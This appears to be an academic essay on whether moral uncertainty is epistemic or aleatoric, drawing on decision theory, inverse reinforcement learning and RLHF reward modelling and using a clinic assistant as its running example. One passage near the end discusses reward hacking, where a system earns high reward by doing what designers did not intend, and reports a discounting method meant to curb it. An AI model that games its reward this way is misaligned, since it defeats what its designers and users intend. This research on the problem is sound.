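Moral judgements, another candidate for the cell, vary in ways that look random, but this variation is empirical. Perhaps 60 of the clinic's 100 nurses would tell the daughter, and nobody can predict what the next one will say. A single nurse might favour telling her when rested and oppose it after a long shift. These are facts about nurses, just as disagreements among annotators, the people who label training data, are facts about annotators. Someone who knew what every nurse thought at every moment could still be unsure which of them was right.

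### What would reduce moral uncertainty

In machine learning, uncertainty is epistemic only if more data or a better model could reduce it, so uncertainty that does not come from chance may still not be epistemic. Data can help with a moral question, but mostly by settling the empirical questions around it. For example, a survey might show that nine in ten patients forgive a disclosure to their family, but not how much the tenth patient's privacy should count.

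Other kinds of inquiry address that more directly. A colleague might ask whether the assistant would also tell an estranged brother, and if not, why being family should matter in the daughter's case. A nurse who has sat with a family that learned the truth too late may better understand the value of those weeks of preparation. Testimony can also help. Someone who is evenly divided and trusts an adviser to be right about such cases four times in five should become 80% confident in the adviser's opinion after hearing it. But that success rate is hard to establish, because nobody has a set of known correct answers to check the adviser's opinions against.

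Moral arguments also use examples differently from statistical sampling, which requires real observations. Väyrynen points out that arguments about whether killing is worse than letting die depend on the features of a case, not on which possible world it comes from. An imagined trolley case therefore serves as well as a real one, and a thousand real accidents of the same design would add little to it.

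Uncertainty in mathematics is a closer comparison. Nolan notes that many rational people are not completely certain they have added up a restaurant bill correctly, and advises against a bet in which you win a dollar if the sum is right and lose everything you own if it is wrong. Yet on the standard view, sums such as 78 + 113 = 191 are necessary truths, and they do not depend on any chance process.

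Collecting cases can even mislead. Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n. It holds for every n from 0 to 39, so someone who sampled only from those forty cases would grow more and more confident. A moment's thought shows that the claim is false, because if n is 41, all three terms are multiples of 41, and so is their sum. Before anyone has had that thought, the uncertainty is ignorance that thinking can remove but further sampling from the same forty cases cannot. An unproved theorem leaves mathematicians in a similar position, though the reasoning they need may take years to find.

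The usual way of representing uncertainty, as a measure over possible worlds, does not allow doubt about necessary truths. Because 78 + 113 = 191 is true in every possible world, nobody coherent can doubt it. Nolan's solution is to spread confidence over impossible worlds too. If pure moral principles are necessary, moral uncertainty needs the same solution. When Alice is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, every answer but the correct one is false in all possible worlds, so she has to assign some confidence to impossible ones. Entropy can then measure her uncertainty as before.

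Bickford Smith and colleagues' measure of reducible uncertainty needs a similar extension, because it counts only the uncertainty that more data would remove. Unlimited samples from the forty favourable cases would not correct the mistake about primes, but a minute of algebra would. Young made reducibility depend on the method of getting data, but for theorems and moral principles it also depends on the method of reasoning.

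The comparison with mathematics is limited because a proof settles a theorem, and a computer can check each step, whereas moral arguments usually rest on judgements about cases that some thoughtful people reject. Even if moral principles are necessary, that does not make them easier to know. Bhogal quotes Rosen's remark that the difficulties in moral epistemology keep "whatever force they have" however we classify the worlds where moral laws differ. The example of the primes shows that an uncertainty that sampling cannot reduce need not be random, but it does not guarantee that thinking will eventually settle every moral question.

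If no amount of thinking would ever settle how to weigh the patient's confidentiality against his family's need, the uncertainty would be aleatory by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, since nobody would see a way to reduce it. It would still be ignorance if classified by its source, because no randomness produced it. The tests of reducibility and source usually agree for coins and photographs, and engineers rarely have to choose between them. They disagree here, and the source is more useful for predicting what will go wrong. Good and bad luck with treatment will tend to even out over a clinic's many patients, but a mistake about how much confidentiality matters will not, because the assistant will repeat it with every family that asks.

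Some moral questions may have no determinate answer, and doubt about them would then come from neither ignorance nor chance. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* considers whether deciding in such cases is a special case of deciding under ordinary uncertainty.

### A taxonomy that includes all three

Tannert, Elvers and Jandrig (2007), in *The ethics of uncertainty*, put counterparts of aleatoric, epistemic and moral uncertainty into a single scheme. They were writing about dangers to health and the environment, such as untested chemicals, and wanted to know when decision-makers have a duty to do more research. They divide uncertainty into objective and subjective forms, and each form into two types.

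| Form | Type | Cause | What the decision-maker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Epistemological | Gaps in knowledge that research can close | Do the research, or compare similar cases |
| Objective | Ontological | Chance, usually in a complex system | Rely on past experience and probabilities |
| Subjective | Moral | No moral rule that applies to the case | Deduce an answer from more general rules |
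| Subjective | In moral rules | Neither knowledge nor a rule to go on | Rely on intuition |

At the clinic, the uncertainty about the consent form would be epistemological and the uncertainty about the treatment ontological. If the clinic's rules do not cover a patient who is too ill to consult, the uncertainty about confidentiality would be moral. The staff would have to deduce an answer from something more general, such as the Hippocratic Oath. Tannert and colleagues give the oath as one of their examples, and they admit that such deductions often leave the decision-maker dissatisfied.

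The objective half of the scheme is explanatory because it connects each cause of uncertainty with a remedy. Tannert and colleagues think there is a moral duty to do research when it could remove a dangerous uncertainty. An assistant that guessed about the consent form without searching for it would fail in that duty, but one that relied on past results for the treatment would be doing the best it could.

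The subjective half explains less, because a missing rule is only one source of moral uncertainty, and not the one that philosophers discuss most. Alice, who cannot decide whether she must give away her £20, already has rules she could apply. Under utilitarianism she must buy the bed nets, and under a less demanding morality she may buy the meal, but she doesn't know which of them is correct. Deducing an answer from more general principles won't help her, because she doubts those principles.

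Tannert and colleagues also do not explain what they mean by "subjective". If they mean that the uncertainty is a state of the person deciding, then epistemological uncertainty is subjective too, because a gap in knowledge is always somebody's. If they mean that moral questions have no answer beyond what people happen to think, they need an argument for that and do not give one. They put moral uncertainty in its own category without establishing that it differs in kind from ignorance.

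Tannert and colleagues' discussion of Huntington's disease is more helpful than the labels. The disease is fatal and incurable, and the child of one affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene. Which copy a child will inherit is a matter of chance before conception, but afterwards it is an unknown fact that a test can reveal. Some people at risk choose not to take the test because they do not want to live with a bad result. Whether they ought to find out is a moral question that the test cannot settle. Tannert and colleagues recognise a right not to know, but weigh it against the interests of others, including the road users whom an affected driver might endanger.

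## Whether moral uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact

Moral uncertainty may be ignorance of some further fact. If so, doubt about the patient's confidentiality is epistemic, and a system could try to learn the answer. The missing fact might be a moral truth or a fact about what people prefer. Machine-learning researchers have developed the second option in detail as reward learning.

### Four accounts of doubt about value

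Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, question the common view that a single probability function can capture all uncertainty. They start from Leonard Savage's decision theory, which sets out a choice as a table of actions, possible states of the world and consequences. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and doesn't know whether the sixth is rotten. Only the state of the egg is in doubt, because the cook knows what each action would lead to in either case and how bad it would be to spoil the other five. In most decisions, the consequences of the actions or the value of those consequences are also uncertain.

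Bradley and Drechsler classify uncertainty by its nature, object and severity. Its nature depends on whether the judgement is modal (what could be the case), empirical (what is the case) or normative (what is desirable or should be the case). Its object is either the actual world or a way things would have been. Its severity depends on how much information a person has to base the judgement on. Mild uncertainty allows a precise judgement, severe uncertainty allows only a partial or imprecise one, and ignorance allows none.

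At the clinic, the question about the consent form concerns the actual world. If nobody tells the daughter the news, how she would have coped with it is also an empirical question, but about a world that never came about. Severity varies independently of the other two dimensions, so an empirical question can be harder to judge than a normative one. Bradley (2017), in *Uncertainty*, calls the aleatory–epistemic distinction useful but says it falls far short of covering the uncertainties that matter to decisions.

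Bradley and Drechsler use "ethical uncertainty" to mean doubt about how to value consequences. "Ethical" here covers whatever matters to the person deciding, so some of their examples are about cars and hobbies. They compare four accounts of this doubt.

| Account | What the person is unsure of | The doubt at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism | Ordinary features of the outcome | What disclosure would lead to |
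| Cognitivism | A normative fact | Whether disclosure is in fact better |
| Preference account | Someone's tastes or basic preferences | What the patient, his family and the staff prefer |
| Non-reductive account | How good the outcome would be, even given all the facts | How much weight his confidentiality deserves |

Subjectivists hold that an outcome is valuable to a person just because the person desires it. Suppose a lottery's prize is the latest Porsche, and someone thinking of entering doesn't know how fast, safe or comfortable it is. That person is unsure how much the prize is worth only because they lack information about the car. Subjectivists think all apparent doubt about value is like this. But a buyer who has read every specification of a Porsche and a Ferrari may still be unsure whether speed matters more than safety. Subjectivists have to deny that any doubt about value remains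 once the buyer knows the facts, and they would have to say the same of Alice, who knew everything her £20 could do.

The preference account can explain the car buyer, who may have a settled preference that a few test drives would reveal. It also suits an official who knows what a policy will do but not how the people affected will judge it. It works less well for someone deciding whether to take up the violin or fencing. Each teaches a person to appreciate different skills, so the choice will shape the tastes that were supposed to settle it. Someone torn between helping a friend and pursuing their own interests has a different problem, which is to work out what they *should* prefer.

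A cognitivist would say that person is unsure whether it is true that helping the friend is better. On this view, doubt about whether it will rain and doubt about whether rain would be good differ only in which claim is in doubt. On the non-reductive account, they are different kinds of doubt. A person's utility for rain, the number that represents its value in decision theory, reflects how good they judge rain would be, not how confident they are that it would be good. They could know every fact and still be unsure of that judgement.

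Bradley and Drechsler do not choose between the four accounts. On the first three, doubt about value is ignorance of a fact, so its source is epistemic. Such doubt would be a separate category only on the fourth, non-reductive account.

### What a reduction costs

Bradley and Drechsler's main thesis is that converting one kind of uncertainty into another makes the second kind more severe. They compare this to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it makes a bigger mound. They write that total uncertainty is conserved in "a very rough sense". They support this hypothesis with cases but do not prove it.

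In one of their examples, someone unsure whether an umbrella will keep them dry can try to turn this into doubt about the state of the world by listing the wind, the angle of the rain and any holes in the fabric, but nobody can complete the list. The person can instead define a state as one in which the umbrella *would* keep them dry, but then has to assign a probability to that conditional claim, which is harder than assigning one to rain.

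Cognitivism has a similar drawback. It adds claims such as "this patient's confidentiality outweighs his family's need" to those that require a probability. Bradley and Drechsler think such claims are much harder to settle than ordinary factual ones, and that people normally face severe uncertainty about them.

A mild uncertainty could become severe in this way. Suppose a nurse judges that telling the daughter is worth 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. A cognitivist will ask what beliefs lie behind the 6. The nurse might be certain that it is worth exactly 6, or 60% confident that it is worth 10 and 40% confident that it is worth 0. The nurse may be able to give the single number but not the whole distribution.

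Conservation is harder to assess. Severity comes in a few ordered levels, and Bradley and Drechsler give no way to add it up across the other dimensions, so we can't check whether the total stays the same. If the nurse's doubt was already severe, calling it doubt about a normative fact may only relabel it.

A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty with probabilities, can object that severity need never increase. Savage argued that a rational person acts as if every possibility had a precise probability, even when no objective probability is available. If so, the nurse can assign a 60% probability to the claim about confidentiality. *Risk and uncertainty*, a post that counts moral uncertainty among the kinds people face, quotes Dominic Roser's description of the opposing view that some uncertainties come without any probabilities. Roser argues against that view.

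Bradley and Drechsler reply with two well-known cases. In the first, devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely than red. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Ellsberg explained them as a preference for bets with known odds.

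The fact that people choose this way does not make it rational, so the second case matters more. A coin of unknown bias is about to be tossed. Someone can bet on heads, bet on tails, or take a separate gamble with a known 50% chance of the same prize. Under Savage's theory, anyone indifferent between heads and tails must also be indifferent between either bet and the known gamble. Bradley and Drechsler do not consider it irrational to prefer the known gamble. They would represent such a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

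The coin example shows at most that precise probabilities are optional. A Bayesian who uses them can still distinguish the unknown coin from a fair one, since treating every bias as equally plausible leaves some epistemic uncertainty about the next toss. But the Bayesian can't express having no good reason to treat every bias as equally plausible. A few hundred tosses make that starting point almost irrelevant for coins, but moral claims come with no series of known answers to correct a bad starting point. Precise probabilities for moral claims may therefore be spuriously precise even when they are permissible.

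The dispute is about the uncertainty's severity, or how hard it is to judge. Bradley and Drechsler classify severity as independent of nature, so even if their hypothesis is right, moral uncertainty could still be ignorance of a fact, but ignorance that people can rarely quantify reliably.

### Desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis raised a different problem for anyone who hopes to turn judgements of value into beliefs. On what Lewis called the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe that it would be good. Write A for "the assistant tells the daughter" and G for "it would be good for the assistant to tell her". The thesis is then

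desire for A = probability of G

Lewis added the premise of invariance: learning that A is true should not change how much one desires A. Together with the desire-as-belief thesis, this implies that the probability of G must be the same before and after learning A. But ordinary learning can break that condition. Suppose A and G are independent and each has a probability of 50%, so each of the four combinations of true and false has a probability of 25%. Someone now learns that A and G are not both false. Three combinations remain, each with a probability of one third, and G is true in two of them, so the desire for A should be two thirds. If the person then learns that A is true, two combinations remain and G is true in one of them, so the desire should fall to one half, which violates invariance. Lewis concluded that the desire-as-belief thesis fails except in trivial cases.

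The premise of invariance has drawn most of the criticism. Bradley and List (2008), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, describe each possible world by a pair of states, one for its non-evaluative facts and one for its evaluative facts. They assign each state a separate probability and multiply the two. Learning a purely non-evaluative fact then never changes the probability of a purely evaluative one, so the thesis and invariance are consistent. They conflict only when someone learns something that mixes the two kinds of fact, like "A and G are not both false". This makes A evidence about G, and Bradley and List think it unsurprising that learning A should then change how desirable A seems.

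*Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that invariance contradicts Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used. In that theory, the desirability of a claim measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. As someone becomes more certain of a claim, its truth becomes less newsworthy, so its desirability must approach that of no news at all.

The same paper gives a counterexample to every version of the thesis on which things are either good or not good, with no degrees. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a replacement on which a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. On this proposal, a 10% chance that an act is enormously good can justify a stronger desire than near-certainty that another act is slightly good. Broome found the proposal consistent with decision theory, and *Desire, Expectation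 and Invariance* reaches the same conclusion, as long as the content of claims about value can vary. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's proposal can satisfy three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases, so the technical dispute continues.

Bradley and Drechsler think that Lewis's argument cannot decide between rival accounts of value, whether or not it succeeds. They restate it in Savage's theory and observe that it doesn't require facts about goodness independent of what the agent desires. "Good" could mean objectively good or good by the agent's own lights. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* makes the same point with a subjectivist version of the thesis, on which a rational person desires a thing to the extent that they believe it will satisfy their considered desires. If Lewis's argument worked, it would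 refute this version too. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explore the possibility that what is good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, which would let the thesis escape the argument. Lewis's argument therefore gives cognitivists no special reason to abandon their view, and the objections to it don't support cognitivism either.

### Learning a hidden reward

Machine-learning researchers have developed the preference account furthest. A reward function scores each outcome, and reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its total score. People find it hard to write a function that captures what they want, so some researchers use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system treats the right function as unknown and infers it from what people do.

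*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to the reward function an engineer writes, treating it as evidence of what the engineer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to favor dirt paths over grass. The engineer tests it on ground with no lava and never thinks to give lava a score. If the robot later encounters lava and follows the written function literally, it may drive straight through.

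Their robot instead assumes that the engineer chose a function that worked well in testing:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in testing)

Here β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. One candidate for the true reward gives lava no penalty, and another gives it a heavy one. The test ground had no lava, so the written function is equally likely under both. If the robot started with even odds, it still has one bit of uncertainty about lava. A cautious planner will then take a longer route to avoid lava, as the robot did in simulations. This uncertainty is clearly epistemic, because the engineer could remove it with a one-word answer.

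An assistance game makes the person an active participant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human observes the parameters of the reward function. The robot starts with a probability distribution over those parameters. Because they share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn. Recent work, including *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), keeps this structure, in which the human knows the objective and the robot initially does not.

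An assistance game assumes that the human knows the reward and only the robot is uncertain about it. That assumption suits someone who wants a particular cup of coffee better than it suits Alice, who doesn't know how strong her own obligations are. If the clinic's staff are unsure how to weigh confidentiality, there may be no hidden weight for the assistant to find. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) suggests that people often have several competing utility functions and combine them with weights that may change from one decision to the next. When researchers force such a person to pick one of two options, they may record a preference that the person doesn't have.

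### Goals and mistakes

Even if a person has a definite goal, their behaviour may not reveal it, because people make mistakes, many of them systematic. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who assumed that people do what they want, apart from random slips, could conclude that the student liked losing sleep and missing the deadline.

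To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer also needs a *planner*, a rule for how the person gets from goals to actions, including any biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the goal from the planner, because any goal fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. For example, the planner could ignore the goal and always produce the observed behaviour. In a less contrived example, someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it.

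More plausible pairs can be just as hard to tell apart. Suppose a nurse at the clinic decides whether to tell families about a patient's condition when there is no consent form. The nurse gives confidentiality 6 points and rates each family's need from 1 to 10. There are two explanations of the nurse's choices:

- The nurse is *carried away*. Each unit of need is worth 1 point to the nurse, but the sight of an upset relative makes it feel twice as large.
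- The nurse is *clear-headed*. Each unit of need is worth 2 points to the nurse, who makes no mistake.

Under both explanations, the nurse tells the family whenever the need is above 3. But an assistant designed to serve the nurse's goals without copying the nurse's mistakes has to determine which explanation is correct.

| Family's need | What the nurse does, on either explanation | Best choice if the nurse is carried away | Best choice if the nurse is clear-headed |
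|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Withholds | Withhold | Withhold |
| 4 | Tells | Withhold | Tell |
| 8 | Tells | Tell | Tell |

If the assistant starts with even odds on the two explanations, it has one bit of uncertainty about the nurse's goal, and it will still have one bit after watching a million such decisions. If its designers apply the entropy decomposition to the nurse's next choice, they will get a total uncertainty of zero, because both explanations predict the same choice with certainty. The assistant would appear to have nothing left to learn, although it doesn't know what to do for a family whose need is 4.

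This is ignorance, since there is a fact about what the nurse values, but more data of the same kind would not reduce it. In Young's example of the two sites, one label from the other site removed all the uncertainty. Here the source of the missing label is less clear. The designers might watch the nurse take requests by phone, with no upset relative in sight. If the nurse then withholds when the need is 4, this seems to show that the nurse was carried away before, provided the nurse's goals are the same on the phone. But the nurse might instead care more about families after meeting them. Asking the nurse raises the same problem, because the answer is also behaviour, and the designers have to decide whether the nurse's calm reflections are a better guide to the nurse's values than the nurse's actions.

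When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and planner together. Some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the person wanted exactly what they did at every moment, and in another, they had no goals. Reversing both a sensible goal and its planner adds almost nothing to the program's length.

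A sensible account of a person, by contrast, needs a long program. It would have to explain, for example, why people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking of the last digits of their social security number, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with examples but state it only as a conjecture. Their result about reversed goals does not depend on it, and an assistant that picked the reversed goal would do as much harm as it could.

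They conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. They present their result as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further premises. In their case, though, the "ought" is only the person's own reward function, and it takes a further step to get from that to what is morally right.

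### Assumptions that restore learning

Inverse reinforcement learning has an older ambiguity that more varied data can reduce. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when the observer knows exactly how an expert turns goals into actions, the expert's behaviour fixes the reward only up to a term that depends on the situation, not the action. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, and that teaching in a better-chosen environment can remove some of the ambiguity. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) surveys methods that combine several environments, experts or rates of discounting the future. Even with such data, the observer cannot tell the carried-away nurse from the clear-headed one without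 some assumption about the nurse's planner.

Shah and colleagues tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around a grid with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half of them also acted with random noise. A neural network had to infer both the rewards and the demonstrator's way of planning from 8,000 demonstrations. They first assumed that each demonstrator planned in the same way on every grid. This is not sufficient, because a demonstrator who maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one who minimizes its negative, and both plan consistently. So they added the assumption that demonstrators are close to rational, by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner.

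On average, a robot that planned with the inferred rewards obtained 86.4% of the best possible score with that starting point and 2.6% without it. But the network without the starting point was better at predicting what demonstrators would do next. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, it predicted 72.4% of moves on new grids, compared with 63.6% for the other network. It also predicted short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators better. A designer who chose between the networks by their predictions would therefore have picked the one that had learned nothing useful about what the demonstrators wanted.

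Shah and colleagues also gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, so it could learn how each demonstrator planned before inferring the remaining rewards. This raised the average score to 89.5%. For moral questions, the equivalent would be a set of cases where everyone already knows what matters and how much. The experiments used simulated agents with biases the researchers wrote themselves, so real people may be harder to learn from.

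Another approach is to limit how bad anyone's mistakes can be. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward function under which each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result by no more than a declared amount. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. With enough varied demonstrators, the set contains only rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if no demonstrator behaves optimally.

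The same reasoning would separate the two explanations of the nurse's choices. If the nurse is carried away, telling a family whose need is 4 gains 4 points and gives up 6, a loss of 2. A designer who declares that the nurse never loses more than 1 point can rule that explanation out. But the designer can't infer the limit from the nurse's choices. Kim and colleagues assume that the limit they are given is correct, and if the nurse really is carried away, a limit of 1 point would rule out the correct explanation.

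A more detailed theory of error lets a system learn more, if the theory is correct. The standard theory is Boltzmann rationality, under which people choose better options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in value. On a common version of the scale, someone who picks one option 73% of the time and another 27% of the time values the first one unit more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film fan trying different genres. An observer who assumes only that the person's average shortfall eventually disappears can be sure of learning, at most, which option is best. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can also learn how much better it is. A clinic's assistant would need to know how much better an option is, because a new case may involve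 a different balance of need and confidentiality.

Mistakes can even help reveal a person's preferences if the form of the mistakes is known. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person choosing a path near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so their choice doesn't show which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing that they prefer it.

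The theory of error may itself be wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how far a person can depart from each standard theory before the system draws false conclusions about the reward, and notes that no simple model can fully capture how human preferences relate to behaviour. Researchers can partly check a theory of error by testing its predictions. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences and decision errors together to the choices of language models, and predicted new choices better than a model that assumed they pursued the intended preferences perfectly. That is good evidence that they don't. But this kind of test can't distinguish between combinations of goals and errors that predict the same choices, and in Shah and colleagues' experiments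 the better predictor was less accurate about goals.

### From what people want to what is right

Suppose all of these methods worked perfectly and the assistant learned exactly what the nurse wanted, which might be to avoid painful conversations. That would be a fact about the nurse, and it wouldn't settle whether the daughter ought to be told. Reward learning addresses uncertainty about what people want, which is empirical by the philosophers' test.

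Adding more people does not change this and creates a further problem. The patient, his daughter and the nurse may want different things, so a system that serves all of them needs a rule for combining their preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that impossibility theorems from voting theory apply here, and that people may misrepresent what they want to influence the result. In their proposal, the robot maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. Whether a sum is fair to the patient is a moral question that the designers have to answer before the system learns anything.

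The preference account needs a further premise to get from what people want to what is right. The usual one is that the right act is the one people would want if they were fully informed, consistent and able to think calmly. These idealised preferences may differ from people's present wants, which explains how people can be wrong about what matters. The premise also turns the moral question into one that seems to have a factual answer.

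The answer is hard to reach, however. In Bradley and Drechsler's terms, doubt about idealised preferences is empirical and concerns a world that does not exist, so it is likely to be severe. Nobody has observed a fully informed and perfectly consistent person. A system that extrapolated from ordinary people would have to decide which of their traits were errors to correct, which is the problem of the nurse again. Armstrong and Mindermann mention John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements until they fit together, as one attempt to define a person's real goals. They describe all such attempts so far as underdefined and disputed.

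The choice of ideal conditions also affects the result. If the patient were calm and fully informed about his illness, he might insist on his privacy, but he might want his daughter to know if he were also vividly aware of what the coming weeks will be like for her. Both versions of him are better informed than the actual patient, and someone has to decide which of them the assistant should listen to.

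## Whether disagreement about values is noise

Moral uncertainty could also be classed as aleatoric. Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether it would be wrong for the clinic's assistant to tell the daughter her father's diagnosis, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. If the split is noise, like the scatter in repeated measurements of a single length, the developer can average it out. Few engineers defend this as a view about ethics, but it enters their work through the usual method of training chatbots, which gives each response one score and treats the remaining disagreement as chance.

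### One score plus random error

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to produce responses that score well. Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two responses. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to two options, so only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives even odds, and a gap of 2 in A's favor gives an 88% chance that an annotator prefers A.

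Developers fit the scores to people's choices. Suppose response A withholds the diagnosis and response B reveals it, and the 60 people who think telling the daughter is wrong choose A while the other 40 choose B. The gap between the scores that best fits these choices is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The model treats the 40 choices of B as random departures from a common preference for A.

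The formula has no term for who is answering. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are really single numbers. It lists ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values among the things that affect real labels. In the clinic example, the number 0.41 would combine the effects of all of them.

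*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the usual training method: that each person has a preference, that the comparison task captures it, and that combining the answers of people who disagree recovers "the true signal". The paper questions the first two, and notes that a growing literature rejects the third because disagreement sometimes reflects legitimate differences in values.

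With a single scale, the preferences for some pairs also determine the preferences for others. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the gaps in score add up to 0.81, so the model predicts that 69% will prefer A to C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because different features matter most in different comparisons.

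A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula's best fit gives all three responses the same score, which describes three people with firm and conflicting views as if each were choosing by tossing a fair coin.

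### How current methods classify the split

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, explicitly makes the usual assumption that the labels contain random noise and the reward function behind them contains none. All the aleatoric uncertainty is therefore in the labels, and the reward model has only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited feedback. If a million comparisons split 60/40, such a model would estimate the reward gap at 0.41 with almost no uncertainty, even though people disagreed as much as ever.

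The same paper describes a rival assumption, that each response's reward is random and normally distributed. The reward model then has aleatoric uncertainty too, and the more the rewards vary, the closer the predicted preference moves to 50%. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, adopt a version of this, giving each response's reward a mean and a spread. To test whether their model detected aleatoric uncertainty, they reversed a proportion of the training labels. Its uncertainty estimate rose until they had reversed half the labels, then fell as the model became confident in the reversed preferences. Two rival methods did not show this pattern.

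That is the right response to random errors, but reversing labels at random simulates a careless annotator. An annotator who gives privacy unusual weight would disagree with the majority mainly on requests that involve privacy, so a test with random reversals cannot show how a model handles that annotator's labels.

Other simulations also treat disagreement as noise. *ABC-Align* (2026) generates preferences from one true reward and adds normally distributed noise, meant to produce a realistic level of annotator disagreement. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the Bradley-Terry formula to generate 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differ from what they would have been without noise. It suggests that more samples may be needed for the noise to average out. Averaging makes sense in both cases because the simulations were built with a single true reward.

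*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes lowering the reward for an action when a system's own models disagree about the action's value or when annotators do. Singha calls the variation among annotators aleatoric and treats their ratings as noisy samples of one reward, but also takes high variation to indicate "ambiguity in the underlying objective". These two interpretations have different implications for collecting more ratings. If raters are merely noisy, the objective may be definite and averaging more ratings will reveal it, but if the objective is ambiguous, more ratings will only give a more precise average of answers to different questions.

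Caution may still be sensible on either diagnosis. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by doing something its designers did not want. But the experiments used simulated annotators, so the result does not show which diagnosis fits real people.

In *Subjective Logic Encodings*, Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025) treat an annotator's unreliability or lack of confidence as measurement noise. If reliable and confident annotators still disagree, they attribute this to uncertainty inherent in the thing being labelled, such as that in a dice roll. They class both as aleatoric. But a die can land in different ways, whereas the annotators all see the same request and answer differently because of differences between them.

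### Two groups with the same labels

An example with made-up numbers shows what the labels leave out. In a *settled* group of 100 people, 60 firmly believe that telling the daughter is wrong and 40 that it is not. In a *wavering* group, each person says "wrong" 60% of the time, at random. The developer picks people at random from one group and asks each of them once.

| | Settled group | Wavering group |
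|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are "wrong" | 60% | 60% |
| Bradley-Terry gap | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a person gives the same answer twice | 100% | 52% |
| Uncertainty about the next answer, if the person is unknown | 0.97 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Uncertainty about the next answer, if the person and their past answers are known | 0 bits | 0.97 bits |

The 52% is the chance that both answers are "wrong" (0.6 × 0.6) plus the chance that both are "not wrong" (0.4 × 0.4). Knowing who is answering removes all the uncertainty about the answer in the settled group but none of it in the wavering group.

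The settled group's disagreement is therefore aleatoric only for a model that is not given the speaker's identity. In a similar case, two groups of data points overlapped until Hüllermeier and Waegeman added another measurement. Here the missing measurement is the speaker's identity, which more anonymous answers would not provide.

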